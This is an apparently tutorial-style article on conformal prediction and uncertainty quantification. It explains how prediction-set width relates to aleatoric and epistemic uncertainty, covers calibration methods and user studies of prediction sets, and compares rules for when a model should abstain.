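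Five faces of a fair die have a total probability of 83.3%, so a 90% prediction set must contain all six. The oracle has no epistemic uncertainty about the die, yet it still lists every face. Sets with only three faces would miss half the throws, even though they would look more informative. A wide set therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is defective, and any set smaller than the oracle's falls short of the required coverage for that input.

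The argument has two exceptions. The first is a set chosen partly at random. The oracle could always list five faces and add the sixth with probability 0.4, which gives exactly 90% coverage with an average of 5.4 faces. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* shows that such randomized sets are the smallest possible, but they can even be empty. In the paper's example, one label has a probability of 0.6 and the required coverage is 50%, so the randomized set is empty one time in six.

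The second exception arises when only marginal coverage matters. Suppose half of all throws use a fair die and half use a loaded die that always lands on six, and the oracle knows which die is used. A one-face set covers every throw of the loaded die and a five-face set covers 83.3% of the fair throws, so marginal coverage is 91.7%. This is above the target, even though the sets for the fair die are too small. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) guards against this by requiring the target coverage separately for sets of each size, which the five-face sets would fail. The same requirement also catches large sets that cover too often and should lose some of their labels.

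### Sets for continuous targets

If the target is a duration, the size of a set is its total length. Suppose trip times follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 3. The shortest set that contains 90% of trips runs from 5.1 to 14.9 minutes, which is 1.645 standard deviations, or 4.9 minutes, on either side of the mean. An interval half as long with the same center would contain only 59% of trips.

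Much as with labels, the shortest set that reaches the required probability consists of all the values whose probability density is above a cutoff, as long as the density has no flat stretches. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) proves this. With discrete targets, several sets of the smallest size may reach the required probability. *Smallest covering regions and highest density regions for discrete distributions* (2022) breaks such ties by using the set with the highest probability.

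The values above the cutoff can lie in separate intervals. Suppose a bus route crosses a railway line. Trips take about 20 minutes if the crossing is open and about 40 if it is closed. The two cases are equally likely, and trip times in each have a standard deviation of 1 minute. The app has no information about which will happen. The oracle's 90% set is two short intervals, from 18.4 to 21.6 minutes and from 38.4 to 41.6, with a total length of 6.6 minutes. The shortest single interval with the same coverage runs from 18.7 to 41.3 minutes and is more than three times as long, mostly because it includes durations that almost never occur.

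Replacing the two peaks with a single bell curve makes the set even longer. A bell curve with the same mean of 30 minutes and variance of 101 has a 90% interval from 13.5 to 46.5 minutes, which contains practically every trip. The extra width comes from the choice of curve, not from chance. *Flexible Conformal Highest Predictive Conditional Density Sets* (2024) therefore starts by estimating the whole density and recommends a single-peaked estimator only if there is good reason to believe the distribution has one peak.

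### How entropy limits the size of a set

Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, connect the size of prediction sets to the randomness of the target. If there are M possible labels and the sets miss the target with probability at most α, where α is below one half, then

H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α log M + average of log |C|

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the entropy of the true distribution, averaged over inputs. |C| is the number of labels in a set C, and h(α) is the entropy of an event with probability α.

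The three terms on the right come from identifying the label in steps. Finding out whether the set contains the label takes at most h(α) nats of information on average. If it doesn't, which happens with probability at most α, identifying the label takes at most log M more nats. If it does, choosing among the set's members takes at most log |C| more. Since these steps identify the label, on average they take at least as much information as its entropy.

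Rearranging the inequality gives a lower limit on the average size of the sets. With 1,000 equally likely labels, the entropy is 6.91 nats, and 90% coverage requires an average log size of at least 5.89, or about 362 labels. The oracle needs 900, so the limit is loose. Correia and colleagues derive a sharper version, which counts only the labels outside the set when the set misses and gives the last term a weight close to the coverage. This version is exact in this example when the calibration set is large.

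New inputs can lower the conditional entropy, as the die's spin did earlier, so Correia and colleagues expect this side information to make prediction sets smaller. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the expected reduction in set size, using a form of mutual information adapted to conformal prediction.

Entropy limits the size of a prediction set but doesn't determine it. If one label has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.25 nats, but the smallest 90% set contains a single label. Three equally likely labels have a lower entropy, 1.10 nats, but a 90% set must contain all three.

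In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between set size and the entropy of a model's predictions for galaxies that astronomers find hard to classify. They suggest that the two measure different aspects of uncertainty. However, the sets and the entropies came from different neural networks, which may explain some of the mismatch.

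Walls and colleagues also explain how labels can hide randomness. Suppose 60% of astronomers would put a galaxy in one class and 40% in another. If the dataset records only the majority's choice, a set with that one class will always contain the recorded label, but it will contain only 60% of the astronomers' answers. The set is narrow because the majority vote removed the disagreement from the data before coverage was measured.

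### Scoring rules reward the right spread

Researchers often evaluate forecasts with a proper scoring rule, such as logarithmic loss, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. For a fair coin, a forecast of 0.5 for heads always has a loss of 0.693 nats. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 when the coin lands heads and 2.303 when it lands tails, or about 1.20 on average.

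No forecaster can avoid the first 0.693 nats, which is the coin's entropy. The other 0.511 nats is the regret of the confident forecast.

The confident forecaster scores better on every flip that lands heads, but needs at least 74 heads to come out ahead over 100 flips. The chance of this with a fair coin is less than one in a million. The Brier score also favors the forecast of 0.5, which has an average loss of 0.25, compared with 0.41 for the forecast of 0.9. Accuracy can't separate the two forecasters, because any way of calling a fair coin is right half the time on average.

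Intervals have proper scores too. A common score for 90% intervals is the interval's length plus 20 times the distance by which the target falls outside it, and lower is better. For trip times with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the oracle's interval scores 12.4 on average. An interval half as long scores 18.8 because of its misses, and one twice as long scores 19.8 because of its length. So this score penalizes intervals that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow.

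### A decision that needs the whole distribution

A shop has to order a product before it knows the demand, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Each unit costs 2 and sells for 5, and unsold units are worthless. One more unit is worth ordering if its chance of selling is above 2/5, or 40%, so the shop should increase its order until the chance that demand exceeds it falls to 40%. This order is the 60th percentile of demand, about 108 units, and gives an average profit of about 242.

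The shop couldn't work out that order from a best guess of 100 alone. Ordering 100 units instead would reduce the average profit by only about 2. But if the product sold for 20, the best order would be the 90th percentile, about 138 units, and ordering 100 would reduce the average profit from 1,695 to 1,561.

If the forecasting system abstains because a standard deviation of 30 looks too large, it discards both the mean and the spread, and the shop still has to order something. Waiting for more sales records won't help if the variation comes from customers' chance decisions, because next week's demand will be just as random.

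*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the full distribution is the ideal output for someone with no other information. That person can use it to calculate the expected loss of each action and choose the action with the lowest, whatever the possible actions and their losses are. A prediction set doesn't show which of its values are more likely, so there is no single best way to use it to minimize expected loss.

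A cautious person can still use the set by choosing the action whose worst result across the values in the set is best. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and others that this rule is optimal for someone who wants protection against bad outcomes and knows only the set and its coverage. The shop's 90% interval runs from 51 to 149 units, so under this rule it would order 51 and make an average profit of about 150, well below 242.

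A cautious shop can do better with a wider set than with the shortest one. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) designs sets around the decision. For each action, it collects the outcomes with the lowest loss until they reach the required coverage. Higher demand never reduces the profit on a given order, so the shop's set would be "62 units or more", which also has a probability of 90%. With this set, the cautious order rises to 62 and the average profit to about 178.

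### Two sets of the same width

Whether a wide set is justified depends on why it is wide. Inputs A and B from earlier have nearly the same 90% set. It runs from 5.1 to 14.9 minutes for A, the noisy busy route, and from 5.3 to 14.7 minutes for B, the new route on which the ensemble members disagree.

If the members' variances for A are right, the oracle's set is almost identical to the ensemble's, because removing all the disagreement would shorten the ensemble's set by only about a hundredth of a minute. For B, if the member that predicts 12 minutes with a variance of 1 is right, the oracle would return an interval from 10.4 to 13.6 minutes, about a third as long as the ensemble's. With enough recorded trips, the company could return an interval close to that one.

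The 90% also has a different meaning for B, because it is an average over the five members' predictions, only one of which can be right. The set contains practically every trip if the true mean is 10 minutes, 99.6% of trips if it is 8 or 12, and only about 75% if it is 6 or 14. B's set is a reasonable summary for someone who finds the five predictions equally plausible, though nobody who knew the true distribution would return it.

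More data would therefore narrow B's set but not A's, if the ensemble has separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. An error that all the members share can also widen a set. For the networks that predicted 34 minutes instead of 30, the 90% interval would extend 10.5 minutes on either side of the mean, compared with 8.2 minutes for the oracle's interval.

### Whether people can use wide sets

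A prediction set can have the right coverage and still be of little use. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 categories. One group had no help. The others saw the model's top guess, its top ten guesses or a conformal prediction set. On hard photographs of the kind the model was trained on, people shown conformal sets labelled 74.2% correctly when the sets averaged 8 labels, but only 52.8% when they averaged about 51.

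The researchers also corrupted some photographs with effects such as blur, snow and frost. The largest sets for the hard corrupted photographs averaged 91 labels. People who saw these sets were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as the 52.2% for people with no help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding the predictions might be better in such cases.

A shorter list made people less accurate than either the full prediction set or no list at all. People who saw the top ten guesses for the same photographs were right 30.1% of the time. Those guesses included the correct label for only two of the ten photographs, compared with nine for the prediction sets.

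The fall in accuracy from small to large sets doesn't measure the effect of set size alone, because the model gives larger sets to photographs that are harder for it to classify. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people with no help also did worse on the examples with larger sets. In its preregistered trial, 450 people identified objects, emotions in online comments or types of named entity. On all three tasks, people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who always saw three labels, although both kinds of set had the same coverage.

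Cresswell and colleagues then made the sets for the emotion task larger with the same model. When the average size rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Accuracy at each set size was similar in both versions, and the version with larger sets had fewer single-label sets, where people did best.

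People may also rely too little on a set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 people labeled images with the help of prediction sets. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could also pick a label outside it, even though they were bound to be wrong whenever the set left out the right label. The results also supported the paper's assumption that adding wrong labels to a set that contains the right one doesn't make people more accurate.

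How much a prediction set's width matters depends on how well the reader can pick out the right label. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes: an expert verifier who recognizes the right label whenever it is in the set, and a guesser who picks a label from it at random. At 90% coverage, increasing the set from 8 labels to 51 leaves the verifier's accuracy at 90% but lowers the guesser's from about 11% to 2%. The people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were between these extremes.

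These experiments are good evidence that long lists are a poor aid for finding a single right answer, but they don't test whether a wide set helps people act sensibly when the target is random, as it is for the shop. Every item in the experiments had one correct label, and people could often find it by looking more closely. Looking more closely at a fair die doesn't reveal the next roll, and no display would raise people's accuracy above one in six. Hullman and colleagues object to judging decisions by accuracy when outcomes are random. A doctor who acts on the most likely diagnosis may have reasoned well even if the patient turns out to have a less likely disease.

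They do suggest that a wide set is often the wrong display. One alternative is to show the full distribution, and another is to use it to calculate the best action. Both work well only if the probabilities are reliable, and Hullman and colleagues note that the amount of data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes. The person may also have information that the model lacks. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient can have good reason to depart from probabilities based on a photograph alone.

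Another option is to ask a coarser question. A set of forty dog breeds is long, but it clearly answers whether a photograph shows a dog. A passenger on route A whose train leaves in 15 minutes may not know how to use an interval from 5.1 to 14.9 minutes. The same distribution gives her a 5% chance of missing the train, which she can weigh against the price of a taxi.

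## Building a prediction set with a coverage guarantee

The interval from 5.1 to 14.9 minutes for route A contains 90% of trips only if the ensemble's mean and variance are right. Conformal prediction intervals reach their target coverage on average even if the ensemble's mean is wrong or its variances are far off.

### Split conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, the usual version, the company sets aside some of the recorded trips as a *calibration set* and trains the ensemble on the rest. It then scores each calibration trip by how badly the prediction missed, and picks one of the larger scores as a threshold. The prediction set for a new trip contains every duration whose score would be at or below the threshold.

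With an ensemble, a natural score is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation:

score = |y − μ̄| / √(total variance)

For n calibration trips and an allowed miss rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 trips and 90% coverage, that is 0.9 × 100, or the 90th smallest score. Suppose it turns out to be 2.0. The interval for a new trip is then

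μ̄ ± 2.0 × √(total variance)

Routes A and B both have a predicted mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 3, so both get the interval from 4 to 16 minutes. If the errors follow a bell curve and the ensemble's standard deviations are right, the threshold should be near 1.645. A threshold of 2.0 suggests that the ensemble's standard deviations are too small.

The rule uses the 90th smallest score because the new trip also has a score, which is still unknown. If the new trip is no different in kind from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It falls at or below the 90th smallest calibration score if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. With only eight calibration trips, the rule would require a ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to be infinitely wide.

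### What the guarantee covers

The argument about ranks assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration trips and the new trip doesn't change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from the same population satisfy it. Calibrating on summer trips and predicting winter ones violates it, and so does calibrating on trips that the ensemble trained on, because its errors on those trips are smaller than its errors on new ones. The coverage guarantee holds however inaccurate the ensemble is, but a poor ensemble makes the intervals wide.

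The marginal guarantee averages over all inputs and all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The coverage from any one calibration set varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 trips and about 1 point for 999 trips.

Conditional coverage would be more useful, but *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2023) cites earlier proofs that no method can guarantee it non-trivially for every possible distribution when the inputs vary continuously. An exact combination of departure time and rainfall never recurs, so the calibration set contains no other trip with the same inputs. Without assumptions about the distribution, we can't rule out that trips with exactly those inputs behave unlike all the others. A method could guarantee coverage for them only by giving useless answers,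 such as an interval that covers the whole number line. Researchers therefore keep the marginal guarantee and try to get close to conditional coverage in practice.

### One width for every trip

Many introductions to conformal prediction use the plain error |y − μ̄| as the score, which gives every interval the same width. Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* that each error is the sum of the noise in that trip and the model's own error for those inputs. The threshold is a single number taken from the pooled calibration errors, so it can't show whether a large error on the next trip would come from noise or from the model. The constant width suits every input only if both the noise and the model's error are the same everywhere.

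Suppose half the trips run on a quiet route, where durations have a standard deviation of 1 minute, and half on a busy route, where it is 5 minutes. The ensemble predicts both means correctly, and durations on each route are normally distributed. The constant interval with 90% marginal coverage extends about 6.4 minutes on either side of the mean. It contains nearly every quiet trip but only 80% of busy ones. Covering 90% of trips on each route would take 1.6 minutes on either side for the quiet route and 8.2 for the busy one, so the constant interval is nearly four times as wide as necessary where durations are predictable and too narrow where they vary more.

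Sale and colleagues describe how to fix this by dividing each error by an estimate of the noise at that input. If the estimates are right, the resulting scores have the same distribution on both routes, the threshold is 1.645, and each route gets a prediction set of the right width.

Sale and colleagues argue that this also works if the model has the same error everywhere, but it is exact only if that error is zero. Suppose the ensemble's means are 2 minutes too high on both routes and the company still divides by the true noise. The threshold rises to about 2.9, which gives half-widths of 2.9 minutes on the quiet route and 14 on the busy one. Coverage is now 81% on the quiet route and 99% on the busy one, the reverse of the earlier failure. The 2-minute error is larger relative to the noise on the quiet route, but scaling the whole interval by the noise adds most of the extra width on the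 busy route.

### Why one scale factor is not enough

Dividing by the square root of the total variance makes the score account for the model's error, because the total includes the between-member variance. The conformal threshold then multiplies both variance terms by the same factor. This corrects them if both are too small by the same proportion, but it can't correct the ratio between them.

Suppose the ensemble estimates the noise variance at a quarter of its true value and overestimates the epistemic variance by a factor of four. Half the trips are on a noisy route where the members' predictions agree, and the other half are on a new route where there is almost no noise but the predictions disagree. The table gives the half-widths of 90% intervals in minutes.

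| Route | Within-member variance | Between-member variance | True variance of the errors | Half-width with one factor | Half-width with two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 4 | 0 | 16 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| New | 0 | 16 | 4 | 10.3 | 3.3 |

With a single scaling factor, the intervals contain 80% of trips on the noisy route and almost all trips on the new one. The reported variance is larger for the new route when it should be larger for the noisy one, and multiplying both by the same number can't change which is larger. Multiplying the within-member variance by 4 and the between-member variance by ¼ corrects both intervals.

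*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) observes that most methods that combine the two kinds of uncertainty add them in a fixed 1:1 ratio, and that the usual calibration afterwards doesn't change this ratio. It considers deep ensembles especially prone to this problem because both the members' disagreement and the bias in their predicted noise are very sensitive to the training settings. The experiments on training support this concern because overfitting shrinks the predicted variances, and the disagreement can fade as networks get wider. JUCAL's two settings address the same problem for classifiers.

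### Widening the set where its ends are uncertain

Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from a model that predicts the ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, these are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the target. A calibration trip's score is how far its duration falls outside the predicted interval, and it is negative if the duration falls inside. The method then extends every interval by the threshold t at both ends.

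The predicted percentiles already reflect the noise, but they don't allow for their own errors. Adding the same t to every interval assumes that those errors are equally large for all inputs. A later variant by Sesia and Candès multiplies t by the width of the predicted interval, which gives the largest correction to the noisiest inputs. Rossellini and colleagues argue that this scales the correction by the wrong kind of uncertainty. For example, a small patient group might have a narrow range of outcomes that the model estimates badly because its training data included few such patients.

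They propose two corrections based on the epistemic part. Both need several estimates of each percentile, for example from an ensemble of quantile models:

- UACQR-S averages the estimates and multiplies t by their standard deviation. Suppose the average interval is 22 to 38 minutes by day, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at each end, and 20 to 40 minutes at night, with a standard deviation of 2. If t is 1.5, the day interval grows by 0.3 minutes at each end and the night interval by 3.
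- UACQR-P sorts the estimates and uses calibration to choose a rank. If five members put the upper end at 34, 37, 40, 43 and 46 minutes, and the chosen rank is 4, the interval ends at 43. The lower end is the second smallest of the five lower estimates. If even the most extreme estimates don't reach the required coverage, the interval becomes infinite.

Rossellini and colleagues prove that both versions have the same marginal coverage guarantee as ordinary split conformal prediction. To test conditional coverage, they created a synthetic dataset of 100 points. The curve oscillates rapidly near x = 0, where there is little noise and few data, and the noise grows towards x = 1. They chose a neural network that overfitted, and measured its epistemic uncertainty by how much its predictions changed during training. Over 150 trials, all the methods had the guaranteed marginal coverage. The two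 older methods had far too little coverage near x = 0 and too much elsewhere, while UACQR-S and UACQR-P stayed close to 90% throughout.

The gains on real data were smaller. Rossellini and colleagues used random forests on nine datasets and compared the methods by interval score, which penalizes both width and misses. UACQR-P had the best average score on seven of the nine, improving on conformalized quantile regression by about 1% to 9% on those seven. UACQR-S was almost indistinguishable from the older methods. The forests' percentiles often had nearly the right coverage before calibration, so t was small and the way the method distributed it hardly mattered. Rossellini and colleagues also warn that their corrections suit models whose errors come mainly from variance, because estimates that share a bias will agree.

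### Two scale factors

UACQR-S takes the predicted noise as given and rescales only the epistemic part. CLEAR rescales both. Its interval extends on either side of the prediction by

γ₁ × (aleatoric width) + γ₂ × (epistemic width)

In CLEAR, Azizi and colleagues get the epistemic width from the spread of 100 models trained on bootstrap samples. For the aleatoric width, they fit quantile models to the ensemble's residuals. CLEAR then tries over 4,000 values of the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁. For each ratio, it finds the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on the calibration data. It keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, which is equivalent to the interval score.

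The default version has no strict finite-sample guarantee, because it chooses λ and γ₁ on the same data. A second version has this guarantee because it chooses λ on one part of the held-out data and γ₁ on another, which makes the last step ordinary split conformal prediction. Azizi and colleagues still recommend the default because it uses the data more efficiently, and they found that it maintained coverage in practice. All their calibration sets had at least 150 points, and they caution that the two parameters might overfit smaller sets.

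Across 17 regression datasets, the abstract reports average improvements in width of 28.3% over quantile regression alone and 17.5% over the ensemble's spread alone, at 95% coverage. These percentages measure how much wider the other methods' intervals were than CLEAR's, so CLEAR's were roughly 22% and 15% narrower. Quantile regression fitted to the ensemble's errors, which is CLEAR's own aleatoric part, gave intervals only 3% wider than CLEAR's, although its quantile loss was 9.4% higher. Most of the 28.3% improvement therefore comes from a better estimate of the noise rather than from the second scale factor.

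Azizi and colleagues also took the epistemic width from a deep ensemble's disagreement and the aleatoric width from a neural network that predicts quantiles. They report that combining the two improved width by an average of 28.6% over the disagreement alone and 13.4% over the quantile network alone. Since each baseline lacks one of the two terms, these results are better evidence for including both terms than for tuning the ratio between them. The reason to tune is that people rarely know in advance how good the two estimates are; someone who did know could do marginally better in the main experiments by fixing λ or γ₁ at 1.

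CLEAR did better than both versions of UACQR on 14 of the 17 datasets and worse on one, a set of insurance costs. On three datasets, its intervals were mostly 40–70% better by measures such as width and interval score. Azizi and colleagues attribute part of this gap to how they fit the noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second factor either.

The chosen ratio is not always a reliable measure of which uncertainty dominates. In a case study of house prices, the epistemic part of the interval was 0.03 times the aleatoric part when the model was given only two features of each house. With all the features it was 7.7 times as large, and with a fifth of the training data it was 250 times as large. Both increases are expected, since extra features explain some of the noise and having less data raises epistemic uncertainty. But houses with the same recorded features still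 sell for different prices, so 250 can hardly be the true ratio. In that case λ was 100, the highest value in the range that Azizi and colleagues give for their main experiments. They say that λ is interpretable only if both underlying estimates are reliable up to scaling.

### Allowing for several distributions

A method can keep a set of plausible distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of averaging them. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) builds an interval from such a set and then calibrates it. It draws many plausible versions of a Bayesian model, and each version gives a 5th and a 95th percentile for the new input. CREDO discards the most extreme percentiles and takes the interval from the lowest remaining 5th percentile to the highest remaining 95th. Split conformal prediction then moves both ends by the same amount for every input, which gives the marginal guarantee.

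The width of the final interval has three parts. Suppose a typical version of the model predicts that a night trip will take between 24 and 36 minutes, the envelope runs from 20 to 41, and calibration adds 1 minute at each end. The final interval is 23 minutes wide, of which 12 come from noise, 9 from disagreement between the versions and 2 from calibration. More records of night trips might remove up to 9 minutes. If all the versions share an error, however, it increases the calibration margin, which is the same for day and night trips.

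Bayesian models can also be overconfident where data are scarce. A model built from decision trees, for example, tends to predict a flat line beyond its training data. CREDO can therefore widen its envelope where nearby training points are few by discarding fewer extreme percentiles. This choice depends only on the inputs, so the guarantee still holds. Cabezas and colleagues report that CREDO kept its target coverage on benchmark datasets and adapted better to sparse regions, with intervals of competitive width.

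Conditional coverage is possible under stronger assumptions. According to Azizi and colleagues, the classification method in Javanmardi and colleagues' *Optimal Conformal Prediction Under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) guarantees coverage at each input, provided that the credal sets it is given are certain to contain the true distribution. For example, suppose a patient's probabilities of flu, cold and Covid are either 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 or 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. To guarantee at least 90% coverage whichever distribution is true, the prediction set must include all three diseases, because flu and cold together reach 95% under the first distribution but only 70% under the second.

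The impossibility result doesn't apply here, because the credal set already contains information about the distribution at that input. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the credal set, and according to Azizi and colleagues, the 2025 paper acknowledges that real applications don't satisfy the assumption. Five networks that differ only in their seeds don't satisfy it, because all five can be wrong in the same direction.

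### What the size of a set reveals

Routes A and B still get the same interval after calibration, but for opposite reasons. If the company wants readers to know whether more data would help, it has to publish the aleatoric and epistemic terms alongside the interval.

Set size is a crude measure even of total uncertainty. In classification, conformal prediction gives each label a p-value, roughly the share of calibration scores at least as bad as the label's own, and a 95% set contains the labels with p-values above 0.05. Two patients can both get the set "flu" even though the p-value of "cold" is 0.049 for one and 0.01 for the other. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries of all the labels' p-values instead, such as the second-largest p-value. In the paper's experiments, these summaries often ranked inputs more usefully than set size did for deciding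 which predictions to withhold and for detecting a change in the data. The paper presents them as measures of total uncertainty and doesn't try to separate the aleatoric and epistemic parts.

Chau and colleagues also prove that this approach fails for common conformal methods in regression. As a candidate duration moves away from the prediction, its p-value falls through the same sequence of values for every trip, so no summary of the p-values alone can distinguish one trip from another, even when their intervals differ in width.

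In *ConformaDecompose*, Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) try to find out why a particular interval is wide. They start from the ordinary interval and gradually reduce the weight of calibration examples that are unlike the new input, keeping each change only if it narrows the interval. They call the total narrowing the reducible part. In the example with a constant width, restricting the calibration data to the quiet route would shrink the half-width from 6.4 minutes to about 1.6. The company would learn nothing new about how long quiet trips take, because the excess width came from the busy route's noise. That excess isn't epistemic uncertainty in the sense of doubt about the true distribution, and they say that they don't estimate the true aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. They make no coverage claim for the narrowed intervals, and some of the narrowing may be due to chance, since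 the procedure rejects every change that widens the interval.

### Comparing full and split conformal sets

A paper from October 2026 finds signs of epistemic uncertainty in the difference between two conformal sets. The original form of conformal prediction, called *full* conformal prediction, doesn't set aside any data for calibration. To test whether "cat" belongs in the set for a new photograph, it adds the photograph to the data with the label "cat", retrains or fine-tunes the model, and keeps the label if the photograph's score isn't unusual compared with the other examples' scores. It repeats this for every label and every new photograph, so people rarely use it with large networks.

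*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) identifies two opposing effects on the size of full conformal sets compared with split conformal sets. In the full method, the model also learns from the calibration data, which tends to make the sets smaller. But it learns from the candidate label being tested too, which shifts its predictions towards that label whether or not it is correct. If the model's predictions shift easily, wrong labels enter the set and make it larger.

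For a Bayesian model, the amount of bending is tied exactly to the posterior variance, which measures how much the plausible versions of the model disagree. Let p be the probability that one version gives to the label. After training on the label, Bayes' rule reweights each version in proportion to its p, so the average probability becomes the average of p² divided by the average of p. Subtracting the old average gives

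rise in probability = variance of p / average of p

The three coins from earlier illustrate the formula. Seeing one head raises the probability of heads on the next flip by 0 for the fair coin, 1/6 for the unknown coin and 1/2 for the fixed coin. Multiplying each rise by the average probability of 1/2 gives variances of 0, 1/12 and 1/4.

In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs and a network of linked documents, full conformal prediction did worse than the other method when data were scarce. The gap closed with more calibration data or fewer input features, and full conformal prediction eventually did better. This fits the theory, because the posterior variance shrinks as data accumulate, leaving only the benefit of the extra training.

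The difference in size is still a poor measure for a single input. It combines both effects, and because it counts whole labels, it can be zero when the variance isn't. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest estimating the bending itself. They report that this performs about as well as the best existing measures of epistemic uncertainty in many settings. The exact formula holds only for Bayesian training, so ordinary networks need an approximation.

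### When conditions change

Forecasters usually calibrate on past data and predict the future, so exchangeability often doesn't hold. Suppose again that a company's intervals cover 95% of day trips and 70% of night trips, with one trip in five at night. If night trips grow to three in five, marginal coverage falls from 90% to 80%, although neither kind of trip has become harder to predict. Better conditional coverage would reduce this loss, so it is useful even where the marginal guarantee seems sufficient.

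A common response for time series is to recalibrate continually on the most recent errors. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) does this using a sliding window with four kinds of predictor, including deep ensembles, and tests them on six real series from areas such as energy, transport and finance. It aims only for approximate marginal coverage because successive observations depend on one another. With a window of 99 trips, the 90th smallest score will be a very large error once there are ten of them, so the intervals can widen fairly soon after conditions change, though the company will already have published ten bad intervals.

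Recalibration changes the threshold but not the ensemble's ranking of the inputs. Suppose roadworks triple the typical error on half the trips, from 3 minutes to 9, while the ensemble still reports a standard deviation of 3 for every trip. Recalibrating on the window raises the threshold until marginal coverage returns to 90%. Every interval then extends about 11.5 minutes either side of the mean, which covers practically all the unaffected trips but only 80% of those through the roadworks. Separate scale factors for the two terms wouldn't help, because neither term differs between the two groups of trips. To widen only the intervals for the affected trips, the company needs an input that records the roadworks, or an ensemble whose members disagree on those trips.

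## Choosing between a wide set and no answer

After calibration, the bus company's interval is 4 to 16 minutes both for route A, where trip times vary by chance, and for route B, where the ensemble's members disagree. The company could publish that interval or abstain and show a dash. The better choice depends on how harmful it is to give no answer and on what the person who gets no answer does next.

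### Three abstention rules

Chow's rule, from 1970, puts a price on abstaining. A wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and an abstention costs c. Predicting the most probable label loses one minus its probability on average, so the model should

abstain if 1 − (largest true probability) ≥ c

and otherwise predict that label. With two labels and c = 0.2, it abstains when the true probability of flu is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range the exact value doesn't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of 0.88 and 0.96, which lead to the same decision.

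The rule extends to other losses. If r(x) is the expected loss of the best prediction under the true distribution, the model should

abstain if r(x) > ε

where ε is the cost of abstaining in the units of the loss. Under squared error, r(x) is the true noise variance.

Nobody knows the true distribution, so the Bayesian rule replaces r(x) with T(x), the loss the model expects given everything it still considers plausible:

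abstain if T(x) > ε

For an ensemble under squared error, T(x) is the total variance, which includes both the noise and the members' disagreement.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a rule that ignores the noise. For each plausible version of the truth, they compute the regret of the model's prediction. The average is the expected regret E(x), and the model should

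abstain if E(x) > δ

where δ is the cost of abstaining, measured on the scale of regret.

The three coins from earlier show how the rules differ. Suppose a wrong call has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.2. Each rule compares the number in brackets with 0.2.

| Rule | Fair coin | Coin with unknown bias | Coin that always lands the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | abstain (0.5) | depends on the true bias | answer (0) |
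| Bayesian rule | abstain (0.5) | abstain (0.5) | abstain (0.5) |
| Regret rule | answer (0) | abstain (0.25) | abstain (0.5) |

Chow's rule and the regret rule make opposite choices for the fair and the fixed coin. Chow's rule calls for an answer on the fixed coin, because someone who knows the true distribution knows which side it shows. Under the regret rule, the model answers on the fair coin, because nobody could predict it better.

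Setting the cost is hard in practice, and Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) say in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* that it depends heavily on context. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that needs no explicit cost. The user sets a limit on the average loss of the answers, and the model answers as many inputs as it can within that limit. The user can instead fix the share of inputs to answer and minimize the loss on them. The literature calls this share "coverage", a term it also uses for how often prediction sets contain the target, which is a separate quantity. Both versions still lead to a cutoff on expected loss.

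### Why regret reduces to disagreement

The proof that the regret rule is optimal has two steps. The first finds the best prediction when the model answers. Regret subtracts the loss of the best-informed prediction, which doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so the best choice is still the prediction with the lowest expected loss. The second step compares answering with abstaining at each input. The expected regret of answering is E(x) and the penalty for abstaining is δ, so the model should choose whichever is lower.

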